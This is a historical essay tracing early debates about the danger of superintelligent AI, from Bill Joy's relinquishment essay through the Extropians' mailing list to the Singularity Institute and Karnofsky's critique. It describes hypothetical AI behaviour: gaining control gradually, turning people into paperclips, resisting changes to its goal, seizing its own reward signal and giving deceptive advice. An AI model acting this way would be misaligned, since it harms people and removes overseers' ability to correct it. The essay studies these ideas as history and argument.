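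The philosopher Colin McGinn reviewed *Robot* for *The New York Times* together with books by Kurzweil and Neil Gershenfeld of MIT. Tech Monitor reported that he criticised all three for relying too much on the Turing test, which judges whether a machine thinks by how well it converses. McGinn preferred John Searle's argument that a person could follow rules for producing replies in Chinese without understanding a word. In *Letter re. "Hello, HAL"*, Moravec (1999) replied that computer scientists found this absurd, because a person would need perhaps 50,000 years of rote work to produce one second of such conversation.

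This dispute was about whether machines could understand anything, which matters as little to the warning as whether they can feel. Moravec's work was associated with science fiction, as Vinge's was, despite his career in robotics. Holt (1998) began *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders* by remarking that for him robots belonged to "the banal literary culture of science fiction". The Los Angeles Times' *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* introduced the same three books with a reference to HAL, Kubrick's computer.

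### Bill Joy's case for stopping

Bill Joy, the chief scientist and a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was the reader who took Moravec most seriously as a warning. Joy had worked on the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, helped design three microprocessor architectures and contributed to the programming language Java. He did not work on AI, however, and wrote that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine.

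In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) dated his unease to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and one passage troubled Joy more than the rest. It described how machines could gain control without seizing power. People would hand over one decision after another because the machines decided better, until society was so complicated that switching the machines off would amount to suicide.

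On the next page Joy learned that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but thought this did not refute his reasoning. He began showing friends the passage and watching their reactions when they learned who had written it.

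He found more such material in *Robot*, where Moravec recalled that when the isthmus of Panama rose, mammals from North America took only a few thousand years to eliminate almost all the marsupials of South America. Moravec argued that robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. Taxes and other government action might delay this, perhaps for a long time.

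Joy accepted the forecast about hardware. He expected that by about 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough for what Kurzweil and Moravec had in mind. But he doubted that the result would be pleasant, because he had spent his career struggling to make software reliable and had concluded that people overestimate their ability to design things. As a builder of systems, he was in a better position to make that argument than a statistician or a novelist.

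He worried about more than superintelligence. He grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three might produce things that copy themselves, and small groups might eventually need only knowledge to use them. Much of the essay concerns engineered plagues and runaway microscopic machines. A reader could accept those warnings and still think intelligent robots were a fantasy.

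Joy considered defensive shields and found them either unachievable or as dangerous as the threat. The remaining option was "relinquishment", by which he meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He pointed out that the United States had given up biological weapons unilaterally and that international conventions on biological and chemical weapons had followed. Vinge had not considered this kind of case, but it is only a partial answer to him, as Joy partly conceded. Governments had developed those weapons, mostly in their own laboratories, while companies were pursuing the new technologies for profit. Verification would have to extend to private businesses, and Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

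### The replies

In the same month, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a symposium at Stanford called *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*, with Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec on the panel. Kevin Kelly, another participant, later insisted in *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, on his blog The Technium, that the question was serious. An attendee's message to the Extropians' email list, *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, described two debates. One was about the pace of progress towards machine intelligence, which Kurzweil and Moravec expected to be rapid and the computer scientists John Holland and John Koza expected to be slow. The other was about relinquishment, where Joy seems to have had little support.

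Arguing from Joy's own premises, Moravec told the audience that the chance of stopping these technologies was "essentially zero". If the work needs no rare materials or large facilities, nobody can effectively police it. Each small improvement also helps one company grow at another's expense, so the incentive to continue is tremendous. He expected societies to develop defences, as organisms evolved immune systems, and noted that terrorists use dynamite without bringing down civilisation. He also thought that many more people would work against an engineered disease than had worked to create it. His argument is fair for diseases and explosives but less reassuring for a machine cleverer than its opponents, and Moravec himself expected people to lose to such machines.

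Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, also argued that the developments were inevitable, and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of relinquishment. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a sharper reply published on the Extropians' website in May, compared Joy to a scientist who submits a paper without reading the earlier work, and accused him of a "public show of ignorance". This time, people without standard research careers were accusing a celebrated engineer of being an amateur. Their complaint had some basis, since transhumanists had been arguing about these technologies for years before Joy did.

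Joy had already answered the milder objection that experts had written about all this before. He said that knowing about a danger is no reason for failing to act on it. He raised the subject twice at Aspen Institute events, and proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take it up alongside its work with the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss arms control. Writing in *Manifest Technology*, a column in a New Jersey newspaper, Dixon (2000) still presented the essay as a controversial challenge to technologists that October. Because of Joy's standing, the danger received a public debate that Good never got, but governments and companies did not adopt Joy's policy and went on developing all three technologies.

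Hofstadter changed his mind much later. In an interview posted as *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said he could accept machines succeeding people over hundreds of years but found it "quite terrifying" that this was happening within a few years.

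## The Extropians: a movement that wanted superintelligence

The Extropians had been arguing about artificial intelligence, ageing and space travel for twelve years when their website attacked Bill Joy's essay in 2000. Max More and T. O. Morrow, two graduate students in Los Angeles, started the movement. More had grown up in Bristol as Max O'Connor, studied at Oxford, and moved to California for a doctorate in philosophy. He and Morrow published 50 copies of the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in the late summer of 1988. They chose the title as an opposite to entropy, the tendency of physical systems to run down.

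According to *The Extropian Creed*, an email list followed in 1991, the first conference in 1994, and a website in 1996 that soon replaced the printed magazine. Bostrom dates the Extropy Institute, the movement's formal body, to 1992, and it stayed small. In *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, McClellan (1995) counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people who read the email list. The institute was an office upstairs in More's apartment, and he admitted that it was barely getting by.

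The list probably mattered more than the institute. Bostrom recalls that many people first encountered transhumanist views there in the mid-1990s. He concedes the posts varied in quality, but thinks the best were well ahead of anything in print. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so most of what outsiders can now read dates from 1996 or later.

### Superintelligence as something to become

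More published the movement's principles in successive versions. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) listed five: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Boundless expansion meant pursuing more intelligence and an unlimited lifespan, and removing every political, cultural, biological and psychological limit on what people can become. Self-transformation included connecting brains to computers and, eventually, "uploading", or moving a person's mind out of the body and into a machine. He expected people to merge with their technology in a "posthuman synthesis".

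Good and Vinge had imagined a superior machine that people would have to live with. More's readers expected to become the superior minds themselves, so they had little reason to ask how to control such minds. They also had a reason to hurry, because anyone who hoped that greater intelligence would find a cure for old age could die during a long delay. In 1998 More wrote that he looked forward to becoming a superintelligence, "if I survive until then".

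The principles also discouraged alarm. More told Extropians to dismiss gloom and defeatism, and he accused "apocalyptic" environmentalists of hallucinating catastrophe and making irresponsible predictions of doom. He favoured careful development of powerful technologies, but in the same sentence he refused to "stifle evolutionary advancement". A member who announced that machines might kill everyone would have sounded much like the movement's opponents.

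More used the term "spontaneous order" for what free markets and other systems without a central planner produce. He argued that no group of experts could understand and control anything as complex as a society, and he promised to resist any state that imposed its own judgment of safety on people who wanted to experiment on themselves. That is reasonable for an untested drug, since the person who takes it bears most of the risk. More's principle did not cover the builder of an uncontrollable machine, who puts everyone else at risk too. But anyone who accepted his general distrust of experts and governments would find it hard to support a public authority that could forbid such a machine.

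In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) replaced spontaneous order with "open society", a less plainly libertarian idea. He also dropped a sentence saying that some Extropians expected a Singularity, but kept the line that profound innovation "excites rather than frightens us".

### Cryonics and private oceans

The science writer Ed Regis published *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* in 1990, before the institute existed. Bostrom describes it as a humorous look at the fringes from which the movement grew, where some people built space rockets in their backyards and others experimented with psychedelic drugs. More apparently took no offence, since he listed it among the first ten books a newcomer should read. In 1994 Regis wrote a feature on the Extropians for *Wired*. Both Bostrom and *The Politics of Transhumanism* quote More's explanation in that article that he wanted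 his new surname to be a constant reminder to keep moving forward.

McClellan's feature, which the Ottawa Citizen (1995) reprinted within a week, described the Extropians as "a boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". He reported on a Sunday meeting in Los Angeles where a man who called himself Jay Prime Positive talked about owning several bodies. At the end Jay demonstrated the Extropian handshake, but the ceiling was too low for its final leap towards the stars. More told McClellan that he wanted to privatise the oceans and the air because people pollute them when there is no owner to charge for the damage.

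Cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them, also featured heavily in the movement. McClellan reported that More had been the first person in Europe to sign up with the cryonics company Alcor, and that many members had come to the movement through cryonics. Cryonics already had a bad reputation. Bostrom recalls that the public came to see it as a macabre scam after two early organisations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw.

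The journalists did not invent any of this. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, the Extropians' own account, refers to the libertarian orientation of most members. McClellan was also fairer than his headline. He let More argue that Extropian ideas need no new physics, and he noted that scientists in respectable American laboratories were discussing the same things. But he did not mention any danger from intelligent machines. This coverage could hardly have discredited the movement's warnings about superintelligence, because the movement was not yet giving any. But when people from the list began to give them, journalists already had a way to describe these people.

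### Who took part

Not everyone who used the list was an Extropian, and Bostrom points out that some were not joiners. He names Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden, and the economist Robin Hanson among the more thoughtful regulars of the mid-1990s. McClellan treated Hanson as a member and put him first among the magazine's thinkers. Yudkowsky, still a teenager, was posting at length by 1998.

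Bostrom was writing to the list by 1996, when he sent an email that he apologised for many years later. In early 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make transhumanism more academic. The evidence that Eric Drexler was a member is weaker. Max More recommended his books on nanotechnology and Hanson invited him to a debate, but that only shows that Extropians admired him.

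### The discussion of Vinge's Singularity

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) complained that conversations about the Singularity never stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each. For two weeks in September, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians' list. Hanson had also invited Good, Moravec and Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, as part of the 34, but none of them was among the thirteen.

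Yudkowsky had already written the simplest argument for a fast take-off, meaning a very quick passage from human-level machines to far superior ones. Suppose that human engineers double the speed of computers every two years. Once computers as capable as people do the engineering, the two years become two years of the machines' own thinking time. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next one takes a single calendar year, and the one after that six months:

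2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

An unlimited number of doublings would then fit into four years. This calculation assumes that each doubling is as hard as the last, which Hanson disputed. He argued that engineers make the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. Computers had made engineers more productive for decades, but hardware progress had not sped up, because chips had become harder to design. He also doubted that doubling the number of hardware researchers would halve the time needed for the next doubling. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) estimated from the history of economic growth that a much faster mode of growth might begin in about 150 years.

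Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the sum as an illustration. He agreed that nobody could justify extending it to infinity, and said that his real case rested on nanotechnology, quantum computing, and better as well as faster thinking. He claimed only a good amateur's knowledge of the first two. He also wrote that he could produce a superhuman intelligence within five years if he had as much computing power as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

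More was one of the sceptics. He had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he saw no reason for it to improve itself quickly, since human researchers had not managed to make themselves cleverer. He argued that even a superior mind would have to wait for the results of experiments, raise money, and work with slower people and companies. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Alexander Chislenko, another regular, objected to forecasts based on hardware. He wrote that if programmers could imitate a small insect now, computers a million times faster would give them many very fast insects, rather than a more intelligent mind.

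Sandberg thought the first owner of a superintelligence was unlikely to dominate everyone else, because rival groups would have prototypes of their own. He pointed out that the United States had been unable to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons. This is a good argument against one country or company ruling the world, but it assumes that the owners can control their machines. More's argument has a similar limit. If the change takes decades, people have longer to notice a mistake, but they could still give up control gradually, as Joy had feared.

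Vinge told More that a slow transition would be much safer and that he hoped for one. But on the list he ranked a very fast take-off as the most likely outcome. He ranked second the possibility that there would be no Singularity, because programmers would never learn to manage such complicated software. He also wrote that a race between two countries to build a military superintelligence, with each spying on the other and taking bigger chances as the end approached, "might be a real extinction event".

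Hanson was disappointed with the result and concluded that Vinge had dramatic opinions about timing but was not willing to defend them. When Yudkowsky assured him that many technologists shared his own view, Hanson (1998) asked in *Singularity*, a post to the list, why he could find no coherent, editorially reviewed analysis of it. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) republished a selection of the comments themselves fifteen years later in a printed anthology, *The Transhumanist Reader*.

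### Park benches

Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's contributions show how close the optimists already were to the later warning.

Yudkowsky wrote that his "first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". He did not know whether superintelligences would improve people or take them apart for their atoms. He reasoned that he could not work out the ultimate good himself, so the best thing he could do was help create minds that could. He thought that if moral questions have true answers, a superintelligence would find and act on them, and if it exterminated people, it would do so for reasons they would accept if they were clever enough to understand them. He conceded that morality might not be like that, in which case he could be "suicidally wrong".

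He also opposed giving a machine a fixed goal such as serving humans, because the machine might come to interpret "serve" or "humans" differently. He preferred to let it reason its way to its own goals.

Bostrom rejected the idea that a sufficiently intelligent being will abandon its original purpose and choose a worthy one. That might be true of humans, he wrote, but a superintelligence need not have a human psychology. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only aim was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to imagine why anybody would choose to build one.

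At the time, Bostrom drew a mostly hopeful conclusion from this. Vinge had called the world after the Singularity unknowable, and Bostrom replied that if that were true, people would have no reason to try to steer towards a good outcome. He thought they could predict a good deal, because a superintelligence would keep the values its makers gave it and have the power to reshape the world to fit them. Anyone who knew those values could roughly predict the result. He thought the machine could end up with values nobody intended only if someone made a serious mistake.

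Yudkowsky had just given an example of how easy that mistake might be. If a goal that sounds harmless can mean something else when given to a machine, and greater intelligence doesn't correct a bad goal, then well-meaning people could build the park bench machine by accident. Neither man combined these two points in his comment, but Bostrom did in his 2002 paper on existential risks, where people who only want a mathematical problem solved build a machine that turns the solar system into a calculator. Yudkowsky also changed his aim, and began working on how to make a superintelligence benevolent.

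Bostrom's emphasis changed within four years, but the dates do not show whether the list changed his mind or he reached the new view by himself. Either way, he had to drop only the assumption that the builders would make no serious mistake.

### Why the danger could come up on this list

Vinge noticed that the thirteen commentators mostly objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. When he talked about the Singularity elsewhere, people most often objected that nobody could build a machine with a mind equal to a human one, but the commentators mostly did not raise that objection.

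Most audiences in the 1990s thought machine superintelligence was impossible, so they had no reason to worry about controlling it. The Extropians had joined a movement, or at least subscribed to a mailing list, whose founding document more or less assumed it was possible, so they could go straight to considering what might happen next.

To illustrate how strong this effect could be, suppose that one person in a hundred takes superintelligence seriously, and that one in ten of those comes to worry about it. An ordinary audience of 500 will usually include one worried person or none. On a list of 500 people who all take superintelligence seriously, the same one-in-ten rate gives about fifty, enough to argue with one another and improve their case.

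This is a selection effect, and it would occur whether superintelligence was near, distant or impossible. A mailing list for people who expected to meet aliens would also contain most of the serious discussion of how aliens might harm us. So the Extropians' early discussion of the danger does not show that they had better foresight than other people, or that they were mistaken. Their hopes cannot refute an argument such as Bostrom's about goals, because a reader can check it without sharing those hopes.

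The same effect probably made the discussion less rigorous about the early steps of the argument and more rigorous about the later ones. Hanson and More gave detailed objections to a fast take-off because they had thought about the subject for years, but few people on the list had much reason to ask whether human-level AI was coming at all. Vinge admitted he suspected that he had taken up the subject in the hope that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met some inner need. He sympathized strongly with Yudkowsky's essay, and for that reason was careful with it, since many successful ideologies had promised that something wonderful was also inevitable.

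## The Singularity Institute: warning without academic credentials

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, according to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry under its present name, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky was twenty and self-taught in AI, with no degree. At the institute he could try to build the superhuman intelligence he had described to the Extropians in 1998, though with far less money than he had said it would need.

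### From building a superintelligence to preventing a bad one

In 1998 Yudkowsky trusted a superintelligence to work out for itself what is right. By 2001 he no longer did, and was writing about "Friendly AI", a superintelligence that its designers make reliably benevolent towards people. He still wanted to build a superintelligence, and Burden and colleagues describe the institute's early mission as building safe advanced AI for the enormous good it could do. They quote his "default scenario", in which the first machine able to rewrite itself and surpass people soon has the potential for nearly absolute physical power over the world. Yudkowsky thought this power was unavoidable, so what mattered to him was whether a Friendly machine held it.

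Burden and colleagues write that the institute later turned from creating advanced AI, or hastening it, to the safety problems such AI would pose, but they admit that the date of this change is unclear. Yudkowsky has called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete, which dates a change in his thinking but not in the institute's plans. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, and they listed its activities as research, education and conferences.

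The turn was still incomplete in 2010. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, an outside reviewer, still understood the institute to be trying to develop AI, and a theory of how to make it Friendly, before anyone else could. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, did not correct him on this, but answered that until very recently the institute had lacked the money and people to begin forming a Friendly AI team. The worry about unfriendly machines dates from between 1998 and 2001, but some ambition to build a friendly one survived for at least another decade.

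### What a Friendly machine would want

Yudkowsky had distrusted fixed goals since 1998, and his 2001 design tried to make the machine's goal correctable. The machine's main aim would be to become friendlier, and it would revise its idea of friendliness in light of new evidence, much as a Bayesian revises a probability. But such a machine needs a way to tell a correction from a mistake. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, complained that the design relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them.

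In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent machine should follow people's "coherent extrapolated volition", which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and were closer to the people we would like to be. The machine would act on this wish rather than on what people ask for or want at the moment. If someone reached for a glass of poison, thinking it was water, the machine would take it away because he would not want it if he knew what was in it. It would extrapolate everyone's wishes in this way and act only where they broadly agreed.

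In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) accepted that this removed the undefined terms but objected that it still discounted the politics of the period before a Singularity. Burden and colleagues point out that Yudkowsky left open how much agreement the machine would need before it acted. They read the proposal more as a philosophy of design than as a blueprint.

The designers would also have to decide which improvements to a person count, and in what order, because a person who knew more might want different things from one who had thought for longer. The designers' own values would therefore affect the result. People would also have to trust the machine's account of what they would want, since they could check it only by becoming the wiser people it described. Good had faced the same problem in 1982, when he considered asking the machine to solve ethics.

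### Harm without hatred

Yudkowsky's best-known statement of the danger is his chapter in the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. It opens with the AI field's reputation for breaking its promises. Most observers conclude from the broken promises that AI is hard, but Yudkowsky argued that difficulty alone doesn't explain the reputation. Building a star out of hydrogen is also hard, but astronomers aren't criticized for failing to do it, because they never promised to. He concluded that people very easily believe they understand AI much better than they do. This counts against confident forecasts of any kind, including his own from 1998.

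The chapter's central claim is that a powerful optimiser, a machine very good at steering the world towards some goal, could kill everyone without hostility. Yudkowsky later set out the argument for the economist Bryan Caplan in numbered steps, which Caplan (2016) reproduced in order to answer them. The first step is Bostrom's point from 1998, that a clever machine need not have good aims. The second is that an AI "doesn't need to specifically hate you to hurt you". If its goal is to make paperclips, it can make them from the atoms in human bodies, so leaving people alive would mean fewer paperclips.

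Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist associated with the institute, gave a more general reason for expecting such behaviour. Whatever goal a machine has, it will usually achieve that goal more fully by surviving, acquiring resources, improving itself and preventing anyone from changing the goal. He suggested that even a harmless-looking chess program could be a risk for this reason.

A machine with a trivial goal, such as making paperclips, is dangerous only if it is powerful enough to act on that goal over everyone's objections. Yudkowsky expected a single machine to become that powerful because he expected it to improve itself very quickly, so his argument about lethal goals relied heavily on his argument about speed.

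Robin Hanson disputed the speed, as he had in 1998. In a blog debate with Yudkowsky in November 2008, he began with companies that make tools. They use tools to improve other tools, sometimes in a circle where each helps improve the next. If such circles are ordinary, a machine that designs better machines needs some further advantage before it can outgrow the rest of the economy.

Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice. He found the other statements in the first step so full of jargon that he could not tell whether he agreed with them, and assumed they all meant roughly the same thing. The vocabulary the institute had developed over the years made the argument harder for an outsider to check, even one willing to go through it point by point.

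### Donors, summits and a textbook

The institute relied on private donations, with a budget of about $541,000 in 2009. The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was its most prominent backer. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, also took up its cause. From 2006 to 2012 the institute held the Singularity Summit, an annual public conference where Kurzweil and Thiel both spoke. Muehlhauser credited the summit with drawing in David Chalmers, who then wrote about the intelligence explosion for other philosophers.

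Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met Thiel through the 2010 summit when they were about to start the AI company DeepMind, and he became one of their first investors. An institute that warned about superintelligence thus helped one of the companies that set out to build it find funding. By 2012 Yudkowsky counted Hassabis among the leading people with serious projects in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle as wide a range of problems as a person can.

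Yudkowsky reached a different audience by writing online. From 2006 he posted essays on reasoning, later known as the Sequences, first on Overcoming Bias, the blog he shared with Hanson, and then on LessWrong. He also wrote a long fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Muehlhauser thought the essays and the story had made more people aware of the danger than careful academic papers normally would. He found the story surprisingly good at attracting mathematicians and computer scientists. He may have been right, although people who came for the story or the essays had not necessarily examined the argument about AI.

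A few insiders were impressed. In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, an AI developer at Google, as telling a conference in Oxford that developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Tallinn described Looks as Google's lead developer of AGI, but Muehlhauser, who had used a similar title, later corrected himself, saying that Google did not really have an AGI team.

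The institute's most valuable recognition came from a textbook. The third edition (2009) of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which more than a thousand universities use, cites Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter twice. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, published on LessWrong in 2011, reported that the first mention is on page 27, where Russell and Norvig write that guaranteeing Friendly AI "is also a concern". They return to Friendly AI near the end of the book, in a section on the risks of developing AI that gives one or two paragraphs each to risks such as unemployment, and three and a half pages to the possibility that success in AI might mean the end of the human race.

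MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) quotes much of that passage. Russell and Norvig give three ways an AI system could be more dangerous than ordinary software. It could misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that is not happening. Its designers could give it the wrong goal, such as only minimising human suffering, which a machine would best achieve by killing everyone. Or its learning could lead to behaviour that nobody intended, which they consider the most serious case. They credit Yudkowsky with the advice to design friendliness in from the start while expecting the design to have flaws.

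They add their own illustration of the difficulty. A machine built in 1800 with the morals of its day would now be fighting to bring back slavery. But a machine that can revise its morals might notice that people kill insects partly because insect brains are primitive. It might then compare human brains with its own and decide that it can kill people for the same reason.

A commenter on LessWrong complained that Russell and Norvig had misread Yudkowsky, because they described the task as building "checks and balances" among evolving systems, which he did not see as the challenge. Even so, two established AI researchers had presented his concern to students as a serious one. They were surveying what several people had written, so the citation does not show that they accepted all of his argument.

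### Karnofsky's objections to the argument

Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good with each donation, and people kept asking it to evaluate the institute. In a June 2010 post on GiveWell's blog (GiveWell, 2010), he wrote that he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors, but that he would attend that year's summit and was open to changing his mind. He gave his full reasons two years later in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). He posted the review on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would see it, and it became the site's most upvoted article ever, according to Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*.

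Karnofsky began with the institute's proposed remedy, a superintelligence designed to maximise a "Friendly" utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how good they are. Even if the researchers believed they had an airtight argument that the formula was safe, and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent if they switched the machine on. The formula might be wrong, or the machine might misunderstand the world even if the formula was right, and the institute itself held that a small error could be fatal. He thought that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

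This is an objection to building a Friendly superintelligence, but it supports the warning. If a hundred experts could not make the machine safe, a company that took less care would be even less likely to succeed.

Karnofsky's second objection concerned the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". A tool such as Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. He argued that a very intelligent program could also work as a tool, listing possible actions and their likely results for people to consider, with no reason to deceive them. He thought that almost all existing software could run this way, and that a very intelligent tool might even help people solve the problem of Friendliness. He was troubled that the institute had published almost nothing explaining why AGI would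 have to be an agent.

His third objection was that the institute's scenario depended on too many particular things happening together. It required a sudden jump to general intelligence, although specialised programs were overtaking people in one area after another. Those programs might change the world so much that theories written in advance would be useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use, and thought it more than 90 per cent likely that its distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant.

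He also rejected an argument he often heard from supporters, that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation because the cause was so important. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number of future lives gives a large product even when nobody has good grounds for estimating the probability. Muehlhauser replied that the institute did not rely on this argument and that the chance of a large effect was not tiny. But Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he met had relied primarily on this argument.

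### The replies about tools and speed

*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012) answered the second objection at length, arguing in part that advice can be dangerous too. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a LessWrong commenter, in which a sick man asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The program, designed to make predictions that come true, tells him that he will certainly die soon. He kills himself, so the prediction is accurate, the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing. If the designers instead reward the program for good results, it may tell people false things that lead them to take the actions it rates highest.

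People also can't check advice they don't understand. A program might recommend a DNA sequence that cures cancer, and nobody could confirm by hand how the resulting protein would fold. Yudkowsky added that much software already acts without human approval. Cars adjust their fuel mixture, and trading programs buy and sell shares faster than a person could approve the orders.

He concluded that designing a safe tool takes much the same expertise as designing a safe agent, so the institute's work would be useful in either case. He explained the institute's failure to discuss the idea by pointing out that Good, Vinge, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not seen tools as the obvious solution either. That is a fair defence against a charge of negligence, but it does not show that tools are no safer. With a tool, people can read the plan before anyone carries it out, which gives them at least one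 chance to stop it. In the comments under the review, Yudkowsky said he did not mean to deny completely that there was a difference in safety.

Muehlhauser took up the other two objections in July 2012. He agreed that Friendly AI was very hard and might be impossible, but thought not trying was worse, because someone would eventually build an agent without it. Even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent.

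He conceded more on the third objection than he seemed to. He said many people thought the institute's case depended on a sudden intelligence explosion, and admitted that its name encouraged this belief. He defended a simpler case, that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they will not necessarily do what people like, and that research now can improve the odds. He thought rapid change was possible even without an explosion. If the hardware for human-level AI arrives well before the software, the first working program could run on billions of machines as soon as people copied it.

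This version is easier to believe than Yudkowsky's 2001 default scenario because it does not require one machine to acquire nearly absolute power. It is also less urgent, since a gradual change would leave time to learn from failures. Under this version, it is less clear that a small institute needed to work out the theory decades ahead.

### Objections to the organisation

Karnofsky separated his doubts about the institute's competence from his doubts about its reasoning. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*, a 2012 LessWrong post that reprinted this part of the review for discussion, sets out the complaints in full. He thought that claims this important, if well argued, should have won more impressive endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to Thiel and Kurzweil, but he had found no statement from either man agreeing with the institute's specific views. He gathered from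 their summit talks that Thiel wanted faster innovation in general and that Kurzweil thought safety depended on transparency and strong institutions.

He also thought the staff believed themselves unusually rational without good evidence. They had not tested that belief by achieving something outsiders could recognise, such as a useful commercial product. When people rejected their arguments, the staff tended to blame those people's reasoning instead of improving the arguments. The institute published little for its size, and its staff spent much of their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

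Muehlhauser conceded much of this. He had already told Karnofsky that the criticisms of the institute's past competence were correct, and he admitted that its arguments were often vague. Two former employees had taken the money. The institute had won judgments ordering them to repay it but had so far recovered only several thousand dollars. He said that when he became executive director in 2011 and telephoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Much of what he did to improve the institute came from a beginner's guide to running nonprofits. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation and had hoped to find others who could.

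Muehlhauser was less apologetic about the lack of publications and products. He said the institute had spent its time building a movement because it needed supporters before it could afford researchers. Commercial projects would have been a distraction, and a forecast about events thirty years away cannot be tested quickly.

These admissions led one commenter to ask whether the institute's staff might also have ignored the basics of AI when they disagreed with mainstream researchers. They had already ignored standard books on management, a subject where real expertise exists. The question was reasonable for donors who could not judge the argument about superintelligence themselves and had to rely partly on the people making it, although mismanaging a charity does not make such an argument false.

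### No machines of its own

The institute had given money to Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, but its own staff had built no notable AI systems. Karnofsky found nothing in their qualifications or achievements to suggest they were suited to understanding the main issues in AI. Another critic on LessWrong argued that Yudkowsky's lack of programming experience had left him with wrong intuitions, and recommended ten years of software development, in which he would find out every day from a machine that his reasoning was flawed. The critic also objected that real programs cannot compare every possible action, so they may not behave much like the perfect maximisers of AI theory.

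This criticism is strongest against detailed claims about how future machines will think or how quickly they will improve, because practical experience would help most there. It is weaker against the claim that people will fail to give a machine the goal they intended. Bill Joy's experience of building software had made him more worried about this.

Yudkowsky offered one case in which the outsiders had corrected an expert. Marcus Hutter had specified a theoretical AI, called AIXI, in exact mathematical terms, though nobody can run it in full. According to Yudkowsky, Hutter realised after discussions with the institute's staff that AIXI would seize control of its own reward signal and kill its users. This is Yudkowsky's account, not Hutter's. If it is accurate, people who had never built an AI system found a serious flaw in the design of one by reading its equations.

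### Dropping the Singularity

In December 2012 Singularity University, a Silicon Valley company that Kurzweil had helped to found, acquired the Singularity Summit. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two organisations. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013. Burden and colleagues date the change to 2012, but MIRI's own announcement (2013) confirms the later date.

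According to the announcement, researchers had also told the institute that they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". It therefore chose a general and rather dull name, like those of university departments and laboratories. The institute had handed its rationality training to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and meant to concentrate on technical research. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* puts the shift from public outreach to mathematical work on Friendly AI in 2013.

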